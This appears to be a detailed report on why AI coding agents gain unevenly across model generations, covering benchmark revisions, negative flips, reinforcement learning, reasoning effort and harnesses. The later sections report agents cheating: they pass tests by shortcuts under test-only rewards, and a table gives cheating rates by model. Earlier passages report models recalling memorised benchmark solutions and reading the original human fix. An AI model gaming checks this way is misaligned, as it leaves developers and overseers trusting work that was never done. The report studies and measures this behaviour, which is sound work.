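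Comparing one model's scores on both versions would show how much of the gain came from the change of test, but none of the four models that Lu and colleagues named in June appears in Cognition's September or October tables. LLM Stats, which tracks benchmark scores, lists 46.3% for Claude Fable 5 on its *FrontierCode* page, but it doesn't give the version or the set of tasks, so that score can't link the two versions either.

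Comparing scores within version 1.1 gives a smaller but more reliable figure. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports a score of 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June. Opus 5.5 scores 7 points higher on the same version. The other 13 points between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 include both the difference between Opus 4.8 and Sol and the effect of changing the test, which can't be separated using Cognition's figures.

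Even a model run on both tests would give only a rough conversion between their scores, because changing the test affects some models much more than others. Cognition ran eight models, including these five, on both version 1.1 and the harder version 2.0.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
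| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 scored 23.9% on version 2.0. It would have scored about 41% if its score had dropped from version 1.1 as much as Opus 5.5's did. On version 1.1, SWE-2 seemed to have nearly caught up with the leaders.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became outdated about 18 months after its release. On the original SWE-bench, the best model of 2023 resolved under 2% of the issues, and some of the tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's attempt to remove the unfair tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 OpenAI published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon quoted their scores on it in most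 announcements of new models.

The best score was 74.9% by about August 2025 and 80.9% six months later. To find out whether this slower progress came from the models or from the test, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

The most common fault was a test that only one particular solution could pass. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for work that nobody requested. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the agent gets a description of only one.

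The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still well above the earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

The second problem was that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with up to 15 turns per task, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash produced the original fix for a task, including the line numbers, when given little more than the task's ID.

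A model that can recall a solution when asked may not use it while working, but OpenAI also found a case where memory clearly helped. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and advised other companies to do the same, but scores have kept rising. In Liu and Han's runs, Opus 5.5 failed at most 34 of 492 tasks. Even if those 34 and the 8 tasks Liu and Han left out were all among the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty, Opus 5.5 must have passed at least 40 of the 82. It had no access to the human fixes online, so it must have guessed the missing details, worked them out from the code, or remembered them. Only remembering them would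 be a serious reason to distrust its score, but the score alone can't show which happened.

Scores can also change when the tasks and models stay the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified, along with the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use. Models' scores rose significantly, and Epoch AI now leaves earlier results out of its main graph.

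OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified has only Python, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But SWE-Bench Pro has already changed. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compared 80 of its original tasks with the revised release. Nine were gone, 28 had new tests with the same reference solution, three had a new reference solution, 37 had only new wording, and three had no material changes. Scores from before and after the revision are therefore not directly comparable.

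### Terminal-Bench starts again

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. A harder version can then replace it, and the same models score much lower on that version. Cognition's September table lists six leading models' scores on two versions of Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
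| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |

All six score within 5 points of one another on version 2.1, but their scores are spread across 38 points on version 4. SWE-2 falls from first place to fourth, with less than half of Astra's score. Version 2.1 could not show that Astra and Fable 5.1 were far better than the others at harder work.

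The older table may still be more useful to a developer whose tasks resemble those in version 2.1. All six models do nearly all of that work, so price and speed are better reasons to choose between them. Version 4 matters to a developer who wants to delegate tasks that earlier models couldn't do.

### One upgrade, four different gains

The upgrade from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows how uneven a generation's gains can be. Cognition's table covers four tests, including DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that typically requires larger changes than FrontierCode. Since a model at 89% has less room to improve than one at 37%, the last column divides each gain by the distance that remained to 100%:

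$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{100\% - \text{old score}}.$$

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 | 33% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 47.5% | 53.3% | 5.8 | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 89.9% | 1.1 | 10% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 | 5% |

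Astra gained little on Terminal-Bench 2.1 largely because Sol's score was already near the maximum. That can't explain the small gain on DeepSWE, where Astra improved on Sol's score by 1.4 points out of a possible 27. The smallest gains could also be due to chance.

Gains are sometimes more even across tests. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 scored 4.5 to 5.8 points higher than K3 on each of the four tests. Cognition's previous model, SWE-1.7, had a much smaller base model, and SWE-2 beat it by 35 points on DeepSWE but only 8 on FrontierCode.

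Improvement also varies on tests of longer work. Opus 5.5 finished 67% of BOBA-Bench's chains with fully working code, up from 39% for Opus 4.8, but on SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra barely improved on GPT-5.5.

A new generation can also do the same work in fewer steps and for less money. At its medium setting, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode 1.1 and cost 81% less. It took an average of 53 steps per task instead of 127, and typically made its first real edit after 18 steps instead of 48. Cognition says users had complained that SWE-1.7 explored too much on simple tasks. For those users, the greater efficiency may have mattered more than the 8-point gain in the top score.

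Costs can rise or fall. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than Fable 5.1's and output up to 30% faster. In one comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra at its maximum setting cost about 15% more per task than Sol.

### Ahead in mathematics, behind in software

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any single test. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this was higher than the pre-Astra trend would have predicted.

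A model with the highest overall score can still trail another in software engineering. When Lee compared the models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra had the highest overall score, 166, compared with 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra also scored a record 170 on the separate mathematics index. On the software engineering index, however, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

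A three-point difference is about two and a half months of progress at the overall index's usual pace. It is also close to the uncertainty in such scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, was nearly three points wide. Fable 5.1's lead in software is therefore less certain than Astra's relative strength in mathematics.

OpenAI disagrees about software engineering, and its *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model state of the art in that field. Cognition's table gives this some support, since Astra beats Fable 5.1 on three of its four tests. Both rankings can be right for the benchmarks they include. Software engineering covers so many kinds of task that a team can't tell from an overall ranking which model is better for its own work.

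Differences like this can also occur within a narrower category. On Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues' benchmark of long projects, Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than Fable 5.1 overall, but it solved only 34.7% of the optimisation tasks, compared with 45.8% for Fable 5.1. A team that mostly speeds up existing libraries might therefore get better results from Fable 5.1.

### When the new model fails an old task

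A new model can score higher than the old one and still fail tasks the old one solved. Researchers call each of these failures a negative flip. Suppose the old model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 70 of the same 100. The 30 tasks the new model fails may include some that the old one solved.

| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 54 | 6 |
| Old model fails | 16 | 24 |

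The new model gains 16 tasks and loses 6, so its score rises by 10 points. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's successes that the new model loses:

$$\text{negative flip rate} = P(\text{new fails} \mid \text{old succeeds}) = \frac{6}{54+6} = 10\%.$$

Calculating this rate requires both models' results on each task, because the total scores alone leave it very uncertain. With totals of 60 and 70, the old model could have solved anywhere from none to all of the 30 tasks that the new model fails, so there could be 0 to 30 flips, a rate of 0% to 50%.

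*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured negative flips, which are problems that an older model solves and its successor gets wrong. It tested small open models, such as successive versions of Qwen and Llama, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and short programming exercises. In one exercise, *n* cars drive in each direction along a road, and the program must return the number of collisions. Every car meets *n* oncoming cars, so the answer is *n* × *n*. Qwen2.5 got this right, but its successor, Qwen3, returned *n*(*n* − 1)/2, the number of pairs among *n* cars.

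Such losses were common. Sheng and Lu tested five updates within the same model family on two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. On HumanEval, the old models solved between 43 and 125 exercises, and each new model failed between 10 and 17 of those its predecessor had solved, or at least 8%. On MBPP, the old models solved between 121 and 296, and the new models failed between 17 and 40 of those, or at least 6% each time.

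Sheng and Lu then looked for signals that could identify these failures without the correct answers. One was the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. Others compared the two versions, such as by measuring how differently they rated the same text. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while the comparisons helped more often with harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every kind of task or every update, and combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single comparison.

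Some of the flips were on questions the old model had been confident about, especially in the harder tasks, so a developer can't assume that a new model will handle everything its predecessor found easy. Sheng and Lu show that a system could send the riskiest questions back to the old model, but most of the signals they use to identify those questions require access to a model's internal calculations, which companies that sell closed models don't provide.

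These results may not carry over to coding agents. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and gave a single answer without running any code. An agent could have tested the collision program with two cars in each direction, seen that it returned 1 instead of 4, and fixed it. But an agent also takes far more steps, and any of them could go wrong in a new way.

### Does the boundary ever move inward?

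Negative flips are hard to detect in coding agents because an agent's results vary from run to run, whereas Sheng and Lu set their models to give the same answer every time. If the old and new models each solve a task half the time, comparing one run of each will falsely show a negative flip in a quarter of cases.

Variation between runs of the same model can easily hide the real differences between generations. Gemini 4 Argon solved 27.5% of the tasks in Multi-step SWE at least once in four attempts, but its average solve rate was 10.1%, so it succeeded in about 37% of attempts on the tasks it solved at least once. If Google had released an identical copy of Argon under a new name, comparing a single run of each would have shown the copy failing many tasks that Argon solved. Fable 5.1 was more consistent, succeeding in about 72% of attempts on the tasks it solved at least once.

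In Liu and Han's runs, switching models changed the result on twice as many tasks as rerunning the same model did, which suggests that roughly half of the changes seen after a switch would have appeared without one. These figures aren't a negative flip rate, because they count gains as well as losses and most of the switches were between different companies' models.

Average scores also occasionally fall after an upgrade. Grok 4.6 scored 48.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 and Grok 4.7 scored 47.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Artificial Analysis's test of long office tasks provides a clearer example from outside programming. GPT-6 Astra's work was more accurate and better analysed than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its presentation was worse.

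The task boundary clearly changes shape between generations, because it moves much further for some kinds of work than for others. There is good evidence that newer models also get worse at some tasks when the models are small and have no tools, but still little evidence of this for coding agents. Repeated runs could provide more. If the old model fixes the booking software's export in nine attempts out of ten and its successor does so in three, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the team has lost an ability that it couldn't have known about from the new model's higher average score.

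## Why does a new model move the boundary, and why unevenly?

A new model usually moves the task boundary because its developer trained it longer on tasks that a program can check, or started that training from a better base model. Letting a model think longer helps with some work, while a new harness usually changes the cost more than the results. The gains are uneven partly because a program can check whether code works much more easily than whether it is well designed or does what the user wanted.

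### Practice on tasks that a program can check

The training method is called reinforcement learning. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing bugs like the one in the booking software's export. It collects old versions of many projects, each with a request and hidden tests, and then repeats a loop:

1. The model attempts the same task several times.
2. A program runs the hidden tests and gives each attempt a reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
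3. The program compares each reward with the average for that task.
4. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers, so that the steps in better-than-average attempts become more likely and the steps in worse ones less likely.
5. The updated model goes on to the next tasks.

If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt *i* and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward for the task, the simplest version of the comparison is

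$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}.$$

If two of six attempts pass, the average is one third. The passing attempts get +2/3 and the failing ones −1/3. If all six pass or all six fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. When each attempt passes with probability *p*, the chance of getting both passes and failures is

$$1 - p^6 - (1-p)^6,$$

which is 97% for a task the model solves half the time, but only 6% for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. This kind of training therefore works best on tasks near the current boundary, and it does little for tasks far beyond it until the model starts to solve them occasionally.

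Partial credit can help with tasks the model always fails, because the model learns nothing from a plain accept-or-reject signal when every attempt is rejected. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a more informative reward to train models to write programs along with proofs that a checking program could verify. On one benchmark, training with this reward raised the share of programs that passed the checker from 66.1% to 93.5%. It also worked better than a pass-or-fail reward under otherwise identical settings.

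### What the training adds

Further training can improve even a strong model. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on coding. This raised its score from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 and from 21.5% to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition had three times as many training environments as for its previous model, and it used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find weaknesses in its automatic checks, which it then fixed.

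SWE-2 gained about as much on three tests that Cognition doesn't own as it did on Cognition's own test, FrontierCode. Cognition could have chosen training tasks that resemble FrontierCode, but that probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

The reward also made SWE-2 cheaper to run. It was

$$R = S - \lambda_e C,$$

where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and $\lambda_e$ sets how heavily cost counts at effort level *e*. With an invented penalty of 0.1 per dollar, a success that costs $2 earns 0.8 and one that costs $5 earns 0.5. The model learns to prefer the cheaper route when both work, which probably helps explain why SWE-2 takes far fewer steps than Cognition's previous model.

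A smaller experiment used the same harness throughout and measured each stage of training separately. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) started with a Qwen model of 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The model fixed 31.9% of 270 SWE-bench Verified issues kept out of its training. It fixed 35.2% after learning to imitate recorded attempts, and 43.0% after reinforcement learning was added. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage reached only 35.9%, so the two stages together worked better than either did alone.

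Reinforcement learning rewarded the model partly for writing tests that catch wrong fixes. On a fixed set of repairs, the model rejected 73.0% of the wrong ones before this training and 87.4% after. Undetected mistakes caused most of the problems in BOBA-Bench's long chains of changes, so this skill could matter more than the higher fix rate.

The same reinforcement learning that helped the model fix many more ordinary bugs did not help it complete larger tasks. It fully solved none of DeepSWE's 113 tasks before or after the training, though it earned more partial credit afterward.

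### A better starting model

Cognition's previous model, SWE-1.7, was built on a base model about a third the size of K3. Comparing all three models gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from the new base model and how much from Cognition's own training.

| Test | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% |
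| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

On DeepSWE, which tests large tasks, most of the gain over SWE-1.7 came from the starting model. K3 was already 31 points ahead before Cognition trained it, and the training added less than 5. Cognition's training mattered more on FrontierCode, which tests whether a maintainer would accept the code. K3 started only 2 points ahead there, and the training added nearly 6. K3's makers had already trained it with reinforcement learning, so its lead can't be credited to the base model alone.

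New generations of a model can improve without getting bigger. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns each of 83 regressions from the histories of 11 Python projects into three jobs. The agent has to fix the bug from a description of its symptom, write a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code, and name the faulty lines after reading the change that caused the bug. The table gives results for three generations of a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, averaged over three harnesses.

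| Model | Bugs fixed | Successful tests written | Score for finding the faulty lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29.3% | 48.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 37.8% | 51.4% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.8% | 73.1% | 25.4% |

Qwen3.8 wrote successful tests for 50% more bugs than Qwen3.5, but hardly improved at finding the faulty lines. This comparison rules out size as the reason for the gains. It doesn't show whether the gains came from better base models or from more training on checkable tasks, because each generation may have had both.

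Size has a less regular effect. Within the Qwen3.5 generation, the model with 27 billion parameters fixed 29.3% of the bugs, and one with 9 billion fixed 16.5%. But a model with 122 billion, which uses only about 10 billion at a time, fixed 28.5%.

### More thinking helps only up to a point

Users can change a model's reasoning effort themselves. Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol at three settings on the same 83 regressions.

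| Effort | Bugs fixed | Successful tests written | Score for finding the faulty lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 59.0% | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| Medium | 65.9% | 64.3% | 32.3% |
| High | 67.1% | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Medium effort brought most of the gain in fixing bugs. Going from medium to high fixed only three more bugs in 249 attempts, at about $45 per additional fix. For writing tests, the same step gave 15 more successes at about $3.60 each. The small fall in the last column could easily be due to chance. Every setting had the same limit of 100 requests to the model per attempt, which may have limited the gains from high effort.

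On FrontierCode 1.1, as on version 2.0, more effort could lower the score. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists medium as the best setting for both Claude Opus 5 (53.4%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (54.6%). In The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*, FrontierCode developer Cheng-Yuan Lee attributes Opus 5's lower scores at higher effort to its tendency to reorganise code around the fix, which the benchmark counts as an error because nobody asked for it. In one task it changed a single character at the lowest setting, but at the second-highest setting it also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code.

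If Lee is right, the extra thinking made Opus 5 do more than the maintainer wanted but didn't make it worse at programming. An instruction to leave other code alone might therefore recover much of the loss.

Other models respond differently to changes in effort setting. The newsletter Critical Insights estimates from Cognition's chart that Claude Fable 5 scores about 11.5% on the hardest FrontierCode tasks at low effort and 31% at maximum. GPT-5.5 stayed between 5% and 6% at every setting.

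More thinking seems to help most with mistakes the agent could have found by checking its work. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced a perfect first version in 5 of 18 runs at high effort and in 16 of 18 at the next higher setting. Most of the failures at high effort were problems installing or starting the software, which an agent can discover by trying to run it.

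Thinking longer helps an agent much less once it has accepted a mistaken request. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini by asking it to fix bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, a difference that could be chance. Changing the prompt helped more. The paper suggests that the model hadn't been trained to recognise when its instructions are wrong.

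### What extra effort costs

Extra effort costs more even when a task doesn't need it. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares costs on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort setting. The average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. The model thought more at each step and took about twice as many steps, rereading the growing history each time.

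At higher effort, models also failed some tasks that they had solved at lower effort. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, gaining five tasks and losing eight. These figures come from one run per setting. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses were about as common as chance would predict, so cost is a stronger argument than these losses against always choosing the top setting.

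Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort also came from Sol finding the existing fix instead of working one out. At extra-high effort, Sol read the original human fix in 75.0% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 15.9% at low effort. When the researchers removed access to the fixes, its solve rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest setting and raising it only after a check fails. For every model and benchmark they tested, this did at least as well as always using the top setting. But the method needs a check that catches wrong work, and agents' own tests often miss it.

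### The harness mostly changes the cost

Harness makers often release new versions, but there is little evidence that the updates help agents finish more tasks. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain when the model stayed the same, and nearly doubled the amount of text the model processed. In Liu and Han's own runs, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models on the larger set of tasks.

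*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while the amount of text processed differed up to 40-fold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also found that the harness affected cost more than accuracy for the open-weight models it compared. Changing the harness didn't solve the problem of long chains either. When Cuadron and Gupta ran four models on 58 of their chains in three other harnesses, none of the 12 combinations clearly improved on the original harness, and five were clearly worse.

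Lynch argues that harnesses lag behind the models and hold them back. In one example, OpenCode split a new feature into ten largely independent subtasks, then did them one at a time. Lynch also complains that agents don't pass routine work to a cheaper model, and that they present plans as a jumble of small decisions that is painful to read.

This argument is compatible with the flat pass rates, because most of Lynch's complaints are about time, money and supervision, which pass rates don't measure. A harness that worked on ten subtasks at once could save a developer an afternoon without solving any more benchmark tasks.

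The harness does change the results for some models. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both OpenCode runs, but only 20 or 21 in mini-SWE-agent. Lewis also found a large effect when the context window was small. A model can also come to depend on the harness used in its training. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on attempts recorded in one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another.

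Whether an upgrade looks worthwhile can depend on the harness. In Shi and colleagues' study, replacing Qwen3.6-27B with Qwen3.8-27B raised the share of bugs fixed from 36.1% to 51.8% in Claude Code but lowered it from 36.1% to 32.5% in mini-SWE-agent. The drop is only three bugs and could be chance, but a team that had tried only mini-SWE-agent would have seen no reason to upgrade.

### The same improvement looks different on different tasks

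Even a model that improved equally on everything would gain more percentage points on some tasks than on others. METR's curve, which predicts a model's success rate from the length of a task, shows why. Suppose the curve's slope is 0.58, close to GPT-5's, and the 50% horizon grows from two hours to eight.

| Length of task | Compared with the old horizon | Old model succeeds | New model succeeds |
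|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | One sixteenth | 91% | 97% |
| 8 hours | 4 times | 24% | 50% |
| 128 hours | 64 times | 3% | 9% |

In every row, the odds of success are about 3.2 times as high as before. But the success rate rises by 26 percentage points on the eight-hour task and by only 6 on the others. A developer whose jobs take eight hours would notice a big change, while one whose projects take 128 hours would still see the agent fail nine times out of ten.

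The 6-point gain on short tasks is more useful than it looks because it cuts the failure rate by two thirds. If the tasks were independent, the chance of completing 20 of them without a failure would rise from about 15% to 54%.

But the shape of the curve doesn't explain all the unevenness. By Cognition's figures, GPT-6 Astra's odds of success on Terminal-Bench 4 were about 2.3 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The same improvement in odds on DeepSWE would have given Astra a score of about 86%, 12 points above its actual score. The comparison is rough because each score averages over easy and hard tasks, but a gap that large suggests that Astra improved more at some kinds of work than at others.

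### Design and intent are harder to reward

One likely reason is that companies can most easily train models on work they can check quickly. A test can show in seconds whether the booking export includes 31 March, but it can't show whether the code is well designed or whether the treasurer will be happy with it.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from the team that develops the Qwen models, compares ways to judge an agent's work during training. Tests require few resources and are fairly hard to cheat, but they cover only a small part of what people want. A language model can judge more of it, also with few resources, but the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Human experts judge best, but they can't review the enormous number of attempts that training requires.

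Web pages, for example, are hard to grade because a page can run without errors and still look bad or respond wrongly to a click. The Qwen team therefore used checklists averaging about 26 items per task, and had a program operate each page in a browser before a language model graded it. This takes much more work than running a test suite, and the grade is still partly subjective.

Users know best what they wanted, but they rarely say clearly whether they got it. The Qwen team analysed more than 125,000 conversations between a company's engineers and its coding assistant. After the opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages gave no clear verdict on the assistant's work, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training on this feedback still raised the model's score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. Companies can therefore train models on users' feedback, but a model learns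 less from each message than it would from a test result.

The Qwen results from Shi and colleagues fit this explanation. A program can check a new test by running it on the faulty code and the repaired code, and test writing improved by 24.5 points over the three generations. Deciding which lines caused a bug takes human judgement, in this study that of two master's students, and scores on that task rose by only 4.2 points. But the researchers don't know what the models practised during training. The scoring for that task may also be too strict, since people can reasonably disagree about which lines caused the bug.

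SWE-2 is evidence against a sharp division between the two kinds of work. Cognition's training raised its scores on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4 by the same 5.8 points, although FrontierCode also grades code quality. Some of the FrontierCode gain may have come from passing more of its tests, but practice on checkable tasks apparently doesn't make a model's code less acceptable to maintainers.

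Better checks can also make it possible to train models on more tasks. A proof like those in Ma and colleagues' experiment covers every possible input, whereas a test covers only the examples somebody thought of. But somebody still has to write down exactly what the program should do. If they specify that the export follows the calendar when the treasurer needs it to follow the invoices, a proof that the program meets the specification won't help the treasurer.

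### When the check and the work come apart

Training on a faulty test can teach a model the wrong thing. It penalises correct work if the test requires something that wasn't in the request, and rewards incomplete work if the test doesn't cover the whole job.

Such faults are common even in tasks that researchers prepared carefully. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In 141 of those 480, the tests relied on something that the instructions never stated. In another 34, the tests missed part of the change or checked incidental details. Companies don't publish most of their training tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether they have similar faults.

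A model can also learn to cheat. In *The Verification Horizon*, a model trained on test results alone solved 40.2% of tasks honestly, on average across three benchmarks, and passed another 28.6% by shortcuts. When the Qwen team trained a model with a monitor that reduced the reward for shortcuts, honest solutions rose to 60.5% and passes by shortcut fell to 0.6%.

With every pass counted, the first model scored about 69% and the second about 61%, even though the first solved far fewer tasks without cheating. Anyone who looked only at the test results would have chosen the first model.

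Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives each model's average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
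|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer can't judge a model's risk by which company made it. OpenAI's rates are much lower than METR's June findings on GPT-5.6 Sol would suggest. But the two organisations used different tasks, so their results don't show how much of the change came from better training.

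Gray Swan's averages can also hide large differences between scenarios. The scenarios cover ordinary tasks in general, so a model's rate on a particular team's code could be higher or lower than the average.

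## Can developers tell which tasks an agent will do well?

Developers can usually tell which tasks will take long, but are much worse at judging how much time AI will save. Developers in a 2025 METR trial expected AI to speed them up and afterward believed it had, but it had slowed them down. Developers can misjudge the current agent, rely on experience with an older model, or overlook the time spent checking the agent's work.

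### The trial where AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free to work without AI.

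The trial measured

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1,$$

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. The result was +19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The table applies this figure and people's guesses to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 min |
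| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 min |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% | 46 min |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 48 min |
| Measured | +19% | 71 min |

The developers predicted task times fairly well overall, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, both with AI and without. But doing the work barely changed their view of AI, probably because nobody does the same task twice. A developer who fixes a bug in 71 minutes with AI never finds out that it would have taken 60 minutes without it.

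The setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and the developers knew them very well. The slowdown seemed larger on tasks the developers had done before, and several said that AI helped most with unfamiliar ones. So they had some idea of where AI was useful, even though they misjudged its overall effect.

A participant raises another objection in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. This developer kept important or daunting tasks out of the study for fear of having to do them without AI. If others did the same, the 19% figure may overstate the slowdown across all their work. But leaving out these tasks doesn't explain the developers' mistaken beliefs, because their forecasts were for the same tasks that METR timed.

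Developers sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier trial of GitHub's Copilot in which people finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but thought they had been about 35% faster. In Paradis, Grey and colleagues' *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), 96 Google engineers were about 21% faster with AI on a more complex task. All these results are out of date because the tools were far weaker than current agents.

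### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the trial's results. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

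The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers also found it hard to report their time when they did other work while an agent ran.

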